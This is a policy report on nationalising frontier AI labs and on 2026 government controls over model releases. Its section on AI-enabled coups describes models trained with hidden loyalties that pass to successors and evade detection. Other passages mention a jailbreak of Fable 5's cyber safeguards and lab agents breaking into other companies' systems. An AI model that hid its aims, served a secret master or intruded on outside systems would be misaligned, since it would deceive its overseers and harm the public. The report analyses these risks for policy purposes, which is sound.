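Other supporters of nationalisation care more about who benefits from AI than about national security. In an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose turning OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies if the companies fail in the financial markets. They think this could happen because a frontier model costs a lot to train and loses its value within months. The best models also behave similarly, and competitors give away models that are only a few months behind. Investors might therefore give up on companies whose products many people still find useful.

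Schneier and Sanders argue that under public ownership, the models could be open to inspection, free of advertising and trained only on properly licensed data. The labs could also stop duplicating each other's training runs, which would save electricity and money. Congress already oversees about $200 billion of research and development, and Switzerland, Spain and Singapore run public AI labs. Schneier and Sanders offer no generous payout to the companies' investors and executives.

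The market has so far moved the other way, as Anthropic's listing showed. The condition matters because in a rescue, unlike an ordinary takeover, the government would pay little for the failed company, and its staff would have fewer private employers to leave for. Schneier and Sanders had considered a plan without this condition two months earlier, when Senator Bernie Sanders (a different Sanders) proposed a 50 per cent public stake in the largest AI companies. Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, praised the senator's aims of democratic control and shared profits but preferred a different route.

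In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that AI companies should be nationalised because AI is dangerous. He compares it to a weapon of mass destruction controlled by a few very rich people. He cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Outsiders cannot see into the labs, so they cannot tell whether such forecasts are sincere or meant to impress investors. Ackerman considers the owners untrustworthy in either case. He also criticises a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that would have regulators block a model that risked killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage. He thinks those thresholds would in effect permit smaller disasters.

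Outsiders know too little about the labs, and inspection would address that more directly than government ownership. A government that owned a lab might be just as secretive as a private owner, especially if it classified its best models as military secrets.

Socialists who share Ackerman's distrust of the owners disagree about the remedy, as three 2026 articles in Jacobin show. *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* favours going further than Senator Sanders's half share. *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* warns that elites could keep control of a publicly owned lab unless the public had a real say in running it. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* rejects the idea, arguing that companies build AI to cheapen labour and a new owner would not change this. A publicly owned lab could indeed keep selling the same software to the same employers. To claim a public benefit,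 supporters of nationalisation have to explain how citizens would influence what the lab builds and who would receive its profits.

### Favouritism, innovation and free speech

In a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer responded to Senator Sanders's plan and to reports that officials had discussed taking shares in the labs. He argues that if the government owned AI companies, officials would have to decide which firms to support, which technical approaches to fund and which uses to allow. Companies would then put more effort into pleasing politicians than customers, and newcomers would find it harder to displace them. Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. These could share out the profits but would not guarantee the armed forces access to a model.

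His main historical example is Alfred Kahn, an economist whom President Jimmy Carter appointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airlines' routes and fares. Kahn had observed that regulators responsible for an industry's performance come to treat existing companies' interests as the public interest. He concluded that the board could not be reformed and helped to abolish it.

The airlines in this story were private companies whose decisions the state controlled, so the example counts as much against soft nationalisation as against full nationalisation. Thierer supports the point about ownership with reports from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which found that state-owned companies suffer from political meddling and are vulnerable to being used for patronage.

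Only three or four labs compete at the frontier, so Thierer's picture of AI as a market of thousands of entrepreneurs fits it poorly, though merging those labs would still end the competition between them. His objection about speech is stronger because a lab's products answer questions. The Trump administration used its special rights in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Similar pressure on a lab could affect what its models tell citizens about the government.

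### How a seized lab could fall behind

The most detailed argument that seizing a lab would defeat its own purpose is a thought experiment, *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by the blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab. It extends the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon into an imagined future. The blogger assumes that a determined government will eventually win any legal fight, and considers what would then happen to the company.

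In the story, the government first compels *access* to an existing Claude model without the usual restrictions. Anthropic copes fairly well because its other customers stay. But within three months the model is no longer among the best, and within a year hobbyists may be running something better at home. Officials therefore ask for the newest model, which refuses some military requests. Anthropic has trained these refusals into the model's weights, so nobody can remove them by switching off a filter.

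The government then compels retraining. Anthropic objects that nobody fully understands how a model's intelligence relates to its trained behaviour. Anthropic loses the legal fight and delivers a version without the refusals, but takes twice as long as usual. Staff have stopped working late and write more memos to protect themselves, though nobody has gone on strike.

Next, three or four senior people leave over a month, probably beginning with alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. Many such people are already rich, and California's lack of non-compete agreements lets them join a rival at once. Their old teams have to reorganise without knowledge that nobody wrote down.

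Anthropic now begins to lose investment, although the government has not yet seized any chips. When jhallard wrote, investors valued frontier labs at about 25 times their revenue, and the labs had promised to buy billions of dollars of computing, expecting to keep raising money. Once investors fear that the state will requisition Anthropic's technology, they pay less for its shares, and the company struggles to pay for the computing it promised to buy.

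Because Anthropic's collapse would also hurt the large cloud companies, the government arranges a bailout. It guarantees loans and computing contracts, and in return demands board seats, regular reports and more classified work. Security clearances then divide the staff into groups that cannot talk freely to each other.

The decline reinforces itself. Employees' shares have lost value, so people who came for the money leave too. Customers switch to better models, so Anthropic loses the usage data it needs to improve its own. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

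### How likely the decline is

Investors still bought Anthropic's shares at its November 2026 listing, after the company's quarrel with the Pentagon and a temporary restriction on its Fable 5 model. They evidently tolerate disputes over access and release. The government has not forced a lab to retrain a model, so nobody knows how investors would react if it did.

The argument about staff has better support. Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, yet jhallard judged in early 2026 that it had still not rejoined the top labs, so talented people and plenty of computers were not enough. A government that seized a lab's files and data centres might likewise fail to keep the particular team that made them productive.

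The story also depends on the lab being unwilling. jhallard assumes that no lab is both at the frontier and ready to do whatever the government wants, and concedes that the problem disappears if one is. That assumption may not hold, since The Cairo Review says OpenAI's work for the government is expanding. If officials had a cooperative supplier at the frontier, they would have less need to coerce Anthropic, and a lab that joined a national project willingly might keep most of its staff.

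If a takeover slowed a lab down, the lab could quickly lose its lead. jhallard put American labs about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. As an illustration, if a seized lab with that lead advanced at three-quarters of its rivals' pace, it would lose three months of its lead each year, and the lead would last 28 months. At half their pace, the lead would last 14 months. A one-month lead over another American lab would last four months at three-quarters of that lab's pace and two months at half.

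The country's loss depends on how many labs the government takes over. If it takes one, that lab will fall behind, but the others can keep the United States ahead. If it merges them all, no domestic rival will be left to make up for its mistakes. According to the Cairo Review, the Chinese government has held back from seizing its own country's labs partly because it fears a similar loss.

### What the national laboratories suggest

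Schneier and Sanders cite America's national laboratories as evidence that the state can run advanced research. The Energy Department has 17 of them, and their history partly supports the claim. Los Alamos opened in 1943 and tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. But its scientists joined willingly in wartime, and no richer employer was trying to hire them.

A later project was slower. The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, opened in 2009. Its scientists hoped to ignite a fusion reaction by 2012 and succeeded in December 2022. Few private investors would have waited that long, so public money made the result possible. But if a frontier AI lab fell ten years behind schedule, its work would no longer be useful. Congress can also cancel a project before it is finished, as it did in 1993 with the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle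 accelerator in Texas, after the government had spent about $2 billion.

The laboratories' use of contractors could also help a government keep staff. Universities, companies and non-profit groups run 16 of the 17 under contract, so most of the people who work there are not civil servants. A proposal on Schneier on Security would instead bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied employees leave. Few might have anywhere better to go after a market collapse, but as long as private labs are worth trillions of dollars, the policy could drive away the people the government most needs.

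### If AI does more of the research

The argument about departures assumes that a lab cannot easily replace its researchers. Every frontier lab is trying to automate more of its research, and jhallard acknowledges that success would undermine the thought experiment. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers may stop functioning under government pressure. If it came to depend on 15 executives and largely automated research, it would be more like an arms manufacturer, which the government already knows how to manage. Officials might therefore do better to wait until research is largely automated before taking over a lab.

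By late 2026 AI was doing much of the routine work. OpenAI reported that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks unaided) completed an estimated 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time when writing the software that runs finished models. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount.

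That answer suggests that agents could replace many employees, but it doesn't show whether they could replace the best ones. OpenAI also warned that part of the improvement may come from researchers handing over different tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

Evidence about who comes up with the ideas is more useful here. The researchers who ran the main stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Infobae reported that one researcher told the company he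 had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

Anthropic's figures are similarly mixed. At difficult points in real research, Claude's choice of what to do next matched a human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But in August the company did not believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

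Senior researchers still had considerable power to damage a lab by leaving, although ordinary programmers had less than they did a year earlier. Computing power may matter more as staff influence declines. In September, OpenAI said it could become a tighter constraint as other bottlenecks ease, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). A government can seize a data centre much more easily than a researcher's judgement, so this change would favour the state.

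Automation would also remove a protection against abuse. Employees make a lab harder to seize because they can resign, but they can also refuse illegal orders or report them to outsiders. If AI systems did their work, whoever controlled the lab would need far fewer people's consent.

### One national project or several labs

Many plans for a takeover would merge the labs into one national project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, compares this with letting several projects compete. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who wrote it, call the work rough and their conclusion very uncertain.

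A single project would have no domestic rival to beat, so its managers would feel less pressure to neglect safety. The benefit may be modest, because competition also leads labs to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research to look more responsible. Regulation could limit the worst effects of competition without merging the labs.

Merging the American labs could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. By pooling its chips, the United States might move faster and gain a longer lead, which would give it time to pause before building the most dangerous systems. But a merged project might become bureaucratic and less inventive. China might merge its own labs in response, or try to slow the Americans by blockading Taiwan, where a single company makes most advanced chips. American leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically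 hard to pause.

Security involves a similar trade-off. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but spies would have more reason to attack it. Despite the wartime bomb project's strict security, the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed its designs from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government could not protect several labs, though it admits that its researchers are not security experts.

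The note's main objection to a merger is that it would concentrate power. The merged project would have no competitor with the technical knowledge to expose wrongdoing, and no commercial reason to share its best models. It would also work more closely with the president than several separate companies could. For these reasons, Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good.

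### How AI could help someone seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines the worst form of this danger. It concerns future systems that surpass top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. Even dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse to obey. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways advanced AI could weaken this check on power.

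AI systems could replace soldiers and civil servants and take orders from one leader. They could also have *secret loyalties*. A chief executive might tell a lab's AI workforce to train the next generation of models to serve him while appearing to serve everyone. Those models could pass this loyalty to their successors, until the armed forces bought weapons that contained it. Or a few people could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to find security flaws or plan a campaign against their opponents faster than anyone could respond.

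In experiments, researchers have already trained models to hide their aims. But in 2025 Forethought judged that nobody could easily give a prominent model a secret loyalty without colleagues noticing. The danger grows if AI takes over those colleagues' work, and if no outside auditor has models good enough to detect the deception.

Both presidents and company executives could exploit these weaknesses. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a head of state puts all frontier AI under a new agency, uses it to win elections and watch opponents, and blames a foreign power for a cyberattack that he ordered himself. He then invokes emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature. In another, a company automates its research and builds a vast industrial base of robots. When the government tries to break the company up, its chief executive has the robots manufacture an army of small drones.

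A takeover would therefore reduce the risk of abuse by executives but increase the risk of abuse by officials. Either kind is harder to detect in a single project, because no equally capable rival can audit its models. A single project also leaves the government and armed forces with one supplier, so a hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect every AI system they use at once.

Several labs, on the other hand, give more people an opportunity to stage a coup. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four labs had an independent 1 per cent chance of producing a successful coup. The combined chance would be nearly 4 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a single project with the same risk. Four labs would be safer than one only if their ability to watch and resist each other cut each lab's risk to less than about a quarter of the single project's.

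Wider access could also let a small group disrupt important digital systems at a critical moment. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that hacking ability like Mythos's will spread to other labs and eventually to models that anyone can download. Forethought proposes sharing most general planning abilities widely, but giving dangerous ones only to several trusted groups, such as auditors and different branches of government.

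### The premises that decide the comparison

The choice between one state project and several private labs turns mainly on five questions.

| Question | One state project looks better if | Several private labs look better if |
|---|---|---|
| How close are the labs? | One company will pull far ahead anyway | They stay close enough to check each other |
| Who can restrain the project? | Congress and the courts can overrule the president | The president can ignore or replace the overseers |
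| How will China respond? | It cannot speed up much | It merges its own labs or steals more |
| What can the government protect? | Only one lab's models | Several labs' models |
| What is the worst danger? | AI escaping human control, or reaching terrorists | A small group seizing power |

People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about the last question. In their 2024 note, Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10 per cent, lower than many of their colleagues do. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher might accept more concentrated power in exchange for a slower race.

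The leading AI companies were close competitors in early 2026, overtaking each other within weeks, according to jhallard. If one of them automated its research well before the others, that competition could end without any government decision, leaving a single dominant project under private control. The evidence on oversight is less favourable to a state project. The Cairo Review reported that when officials restricted Fable 5, several agencies and companies improvised the decision without a settled procedure. A government that has no agreed way to restrict one model is poorly prepared to supervise a monopoly.

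Several proposals are meant to keep some benefits of both arrangements. Forethought suggests a central project that would do only the first stage of training and safety tests, then let many companies adapt and sell models close to its best. Alternatively, labs could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, favours a US-led joint project of companies and allied governments. Allies could restrain Washington, but only if they had real access to the models and some power to block decisions.

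A state can own more than one lab. In 1952 the US government opened Livermore as a second nuclear weapons laboratory, partly to compete with Los Alamos. The two could check each other's technical work, but both answered to the same president.

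## How governments control model releases without owning the lab

A government that can decide who may use a new model has less reason to buy the lab that trained it. The theory of soft nationalisation, developed in 2024, predicted that the US government would rely on such controls.

### The 2024 forecast

The theory starts from the premise that American officials want to keep their country's military and technological lead, which could depend on a technology that private companies are building. Officials will therefore want a say over hacking tools, weapons and China's access to models, but they have much less reason to run a chatbot business.

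The researchers listed 13 sets of measures, which fall into four groups:

- oversight and management, from monitoring a lab to helping to run it or starting joint projects;
- limits on what a lab may train, whom it may serve, what customers may do with its models and how it uses its computers;
- security rules, such as vetting staff, classifying research and protecting models from theft;
- financial control, through government shareholdings or special taxes.

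They expected officials to begin with something close to ordinary regulation, combine whichever measures seemed enough for the current threat, and add heavier ones as the threat grew, rather than follow a fixed order. In an invented scenario set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia hire away American researchers, and Washington responds with a low level of control. In one set in 2029, Washington draws the labs into defence work in response to Chinese drone swarms. The state takes over a company only in the 2035 scenario, after a biotech start-up's AI makes targeted viruses easy to design.

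The researchers thought a full takeover unlikely for several reasons. American politicians generally believe that private competition produces innovation. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI work was so integrated into their other products that the state could not easily separate it. A seizure would also bring lawsuits, frighten investors and possibly end the country's lead in AI.

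One critic replied that these obstacles matter only while officials regard AI as a normal technology, and that officials would find the money and legal authority if they came to believe that AI far beyond human ability was close. The theory's supporters answered that owning the labs would still give governments little extra control, and that official alarm would probably build over several years, leaving time to try milder measures first.

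### Reporting duties and voluntary tests

The US government has tried several of these measures since 2023.

| Step | Who asked | Authority | What the companies did | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | President Biden | Defense Production Act | Had to report large training runs and test results | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| Testing agreements | Commerce Department | None: voluntary | Five companies agreed to give officials early access | From 2024 |
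| Mythos Preview | Nobody: Anthropic's own decision | None | Anthropic chose who could use it | About two months before a public version |
| Testing order | President Trump | Executive order, voluntary for labs | Labs may give up to 30 days' early access | From June 2026 |
| Fable 5 | Commerce Department | Export-control law | Anthropic withdrew it from everyone | 18 days in June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 | Two White House offices | None: a request | OpenAI began with about 20 organisations | About two weeks |

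President Joe Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which was more than any model was then known to have used. Companies also had to report the results of safety tests and the location of very large computing clusters. The order did not give officials power to stop a release. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in 2024 but had not finished it when Donald Trump returned to office and revoked the order on his first day.

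Voluntary testing continued after the change of president. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let Commerce Department specialists examine new models before release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI made similar agreements with the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The department soon took down a web page announcing the new agreements, and The Cairo Review attributes the removal to an unresolved debate inside the government. Company sources in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* said one motive for cooperating was to avoid harsher measures.

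### Mythos Preview and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and decided itself to release it only to chosen organisations, through a programme called Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the government became more involved in choosing them. The first 12 partners were American technology and finance companies, which would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic added about 40 more after consulting security agencies. It then gave officials a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. When Anthropic later said it had added about 50 others, officials reportedly objected to a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab had promptly cut off one telecoms company at the government's request.

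In about two months, officials went from advising on Anthropic's customer list to approving it and removing a name, all without using any law. The company had invited their help, and it could hardly treat access as an ordinary commercial matter after describing the model as dangerous.

Meanwhile the White House was drafting an executive order on testing AI models. In May its cyber office briefed labs, cloud providers, chip companies and banks on a plan to give the government up to 90 days of access before a model's release, according to the technology news site The Information. TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order* reported that the companies wanted 14 days. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to Trump, called the president to warn that the order would slow innovation, and Trump cancelled the signing.

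The version of the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days for government tests. Sacks called the reduction from 90 days "a game changer" in CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, because labs could comply without delaying a release. Labs already spend weeks testing a major model, and the government could run its tests at the same time. A lab that had to wait 90 days could lose its lead over close competitors.

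Under the text, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A lab may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the lab may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the lab and the government choose together. The public could wait longer than 30 days, because the period comes before the release to partners, though news reports often describe it as running up to public release.

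The order also provides that nothing in its section on testing authorises a compulsory licence for new models. But this clause does not remove any power that officials already have, and a later section expressly preserves agencies' existing legal authority. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon researchers then found a "jailbreak", a way around some of the safeguards against using the model for cyberattacks. Amazon told Anthropic about it and, on Thursday, told senior officials.

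Shortly after noon on Friday, officials told Anthropic to take both models down within 90 minutes. The company argued that the danger was small. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model, with civil and criminal penalties for violations. The models were offline by about 10 p.m.

The directive covered only foreigners, but export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The directive therefore applied to many people living in America, including some of Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

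Lawyers doubt that the directive was valid. Export controls usually cover goods, software or technical information that leaves the seller's hands, but a person who uses Fable 5 online sends it questions and receives answers while the model stays in the data centre. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive relied on powers never designed for systems used this way and was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic complied and negotiated. A court challenge would still have been difficult, because the 2018 export-control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agencies, though a company can still bring constitutional claims.

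The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. Administration sources told Axios that it gave access to abilities that threatened national security and that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks said the company had refused to fix or withdraw the model and that the government imposed the controls reluctantly. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only minor flaws exposed, which other public models could also find. It added that applying the same standard to every lab would stop nearly all new releases.

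The public evidence favours Anthropic on the technical point. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's later tests, several weaker models, including a competitor's and a Chinese one, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was disproportionate. Officials have not published a technical case of their own. They may have been reacting partly to the growing list of Mythos users, since the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 appeared.

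On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though the filter also refused more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also gave officials a larger role in future releases by promising the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a shared industry standard. The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic accepted security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

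### Amazon's part

The Fable 5 case is the main evidence that a cloud provider can influence whether a lab's model stays on sale. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass during a call with White House officials about something else, two sources told Herrera and Nolan. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, including other labs' models. The models were offline about a day later.

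Amazon's warning carried unusual weight. Sacks described its source as a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government. An independent researcher with the same findings would probably have been unable to call the Treasury secretary, and would have sent them to Anthropic and waited.

But the case gives weaker support to the idea that cloud providers have become regulators. Amazon reported a problem, and the government decided how to respond. Nobody has reported that Amazon threatened to stop hosting Anthropic's models, which would have used its position much more directly. At least five other companies also called officials about Fable 5, according to Axios, so Amazon's call may have mattered less than its prominence in the story suggests. Amazon's researchers were testing a model that was already public, so a large bank or security company could have run similar tests.

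Amazon's motives are unclear. It is a major shareholder in Anthropic and resells its models, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown. This makes it less likely that Amazon was trying to damage a competitor. It also had to protect its cloud customers, many of them government agencies. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks.

A cloud provider could make more use of this position in future. It can see how heavily customers use a model and may notice misuse before the lab does. It can also delay adding a model to its catalogue, and if officials restrict a release to approved customers, they may need the provider to enforce the list. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic restored it first on its own services, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow. A lab that sold only through other companies' clouds could not have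 restored its model on its own services first.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was still negotiating, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. It called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Neither office cited a law requiring OpenAI to agree.

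OpenAI agreed. Sam Altman told staff that this was the best way to get the model into wide use as soon as possible, a person familiar with the meeting told The Information. On 26 June the company offered a preview to around 20 organisations (the number is from *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). Press reports called these organisations government-approved, while OpenAI said that it had told the government that they were taking part. The company added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. CAISI ran more tests, while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. The company then announced a public launch for 9 July.

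Officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the government approves model releases. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A week later a White House official denied that the government had cleared GPT-5.6. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when to release their models.

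### How well the forecast held up

The events of 2026 support the theory's main prediction. Officials gained influence over releases and customers, while shareholders kept ownership of the labs. Officials concentrated on the models' hacking ability and did not try to run the rest of the business. They also delayed the release of finished models without ordering labs to stop training new ones, which fits the expectation that Washington would avoid slowing American research unilaterally.

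Government control developed in a less orderly way than the theory suggested. Trump revoked the reporting duties in 2025, which left the government with less formal control for more than a year. It then moved quickly to one of the stronger measures on the list, a restriction on customers. An American company's own model prompted the restriction, whereas the researchers' first two scenarios began with foreign rivals. The Cairo Review predicted that officials would gain a clear view of the labs' work before attaching conditions to releases, but they restricted Fable 5 seven weeks before the deadline for their own testing framework.

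The case partly supports the critic's objection that frightened officials would overcome any legal obstacle. Within about a day of Jassy's call, officials had found a statute and used it in a way that lawyers considered doubtful. But they used it to restrict access, and stopped once Anthropic made concessions. This suggests that alarm can speed up intervention without making ownership more attractive, though a much more frightening model might lead officials to choose differently.

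### When voluntary becomes compulsory

A request is voluntary if a company can refuse it without expecting punishment. The June order creates no legal duty to comply, but whether compliance is voluntary depends more on how officials treat a lab that refuses, and on whether other labs have seen that treatment.

Anthropic resisted an informal demand on 12 June and received a binding directive about four hours later. OpenAI received its own request within two weeks and accepted it. Two cases cannot prove that resistance leads to a directive, particularly as officials had distrusted Anthropic since its dispute with the Pentagon. But a reasonable fear of the same treatment would have been enough for OpenAI to comply. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the Fable 5 directive told Axios, calling the result a de facto licensing regime.

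As a rough calculation, suppose a lab can either accept a 13-day delay, as OpenAI did, or refuse and risk an 18-day shutdown, as Anthropic suffered. If every lost day does the same harm, refusing does less harm on average only when the chance of a shutdown is below 72 per cent (13 divided by 18). But a shutdown usually does more harm per day than a delay, because customers have already built the model into their work. If it does twice as much, the threshold falls to 36 per cent. Criminal penalties would lower the threshold further, as would a planned stock market listing that a dispute could spoil. Anthropic had already filed to list its shares when the directive arrived.

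A lab has little legal protection against an informal request, because there may be no formal decision for a judge to review. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A lab could use that ruling only if it showed that officials had threatened it and that releasing a model counts as speech.

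Ropes & Gray (2026) warned clients early that the order's review periods and its class of trusted partners could become conditions companies had to accept. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls the arrangement a soft compliance system. She thinks a company has no room to refuse once the White House sees a security risk in its model.

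Officials can answer this criticism by pointing out that they let GPT-5.6 out after about two weeks, less than half the maximum in the June order, and that Sacks said they meant to review only models with a marked jump in hacking ability. If most releases go ahead without a request, labs keep a good deal of freedom. But outsiders cannot easily check this, because the threshold is classified and the government has kept the framework for using it secret. The White House announced in early August that the framework was ready but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It had still not published the document in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

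### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement about how companies should police themselves. The executives were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that some of their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

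IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control in the accord. First, a company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for attempts to enter systems without permission. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and makes sure managers fix the problems.

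Unlike the June order, the accord gives government testers no role and sets no waiting period before release. Trump called it "morally binding". It has no penalties, and it leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. An auditor chosen and paid by the lab could lose the work by reporting too much. Financial auditors face the same conflict, but they work under published accounting standards and a regulator that can punish them.

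CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines that the White House and the companies added on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day to review compliance, which is weaker than the other commitments.

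The deadlines make the accord easier to enforce informally than a vague promise to develop AI responsibly, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. A listed company that misled investors about its controls might also face lawsuits under securities law. But a lab could still meet every deadline with weak standards and a friendly auditor.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Two of the three largest cloud providers are therefore outside an agreement that covers the labs they host, although a warning from Amazon had led to the year's most drastic restriction.

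### Who gains from writing the standards

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord leaves open whether those standards could become law. If they did, companies would have written the first draft of their own regulation. Companies had already shaped the June order. Its final version required a shorter wait than the original draft, stated explicitly that licensing was not compulsory, and gave companies influence over which models it covers.

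Governments have good reasons to involve the labs, which know how their models fail, own the computers that testers need, and have experience that few people in government can match. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic began drafting a shared standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would grade a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it needs to become a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. A published standard would give officials a scale they lacked in June, but it would also limit the government's discretion over the whole industry, because any lab could use it to argue that a restriction was unjustified.

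The first criterion also matches Anthropic's defence of Fable 5. If weaker models could already find the same flaws, the bypass would score low and the government would have had little reason to act. The criterion is sensible, since a restriction does little good if attackers can use something else. But Anthropic proposed it and has a strong interest in the result, so other people should set the thresholds.

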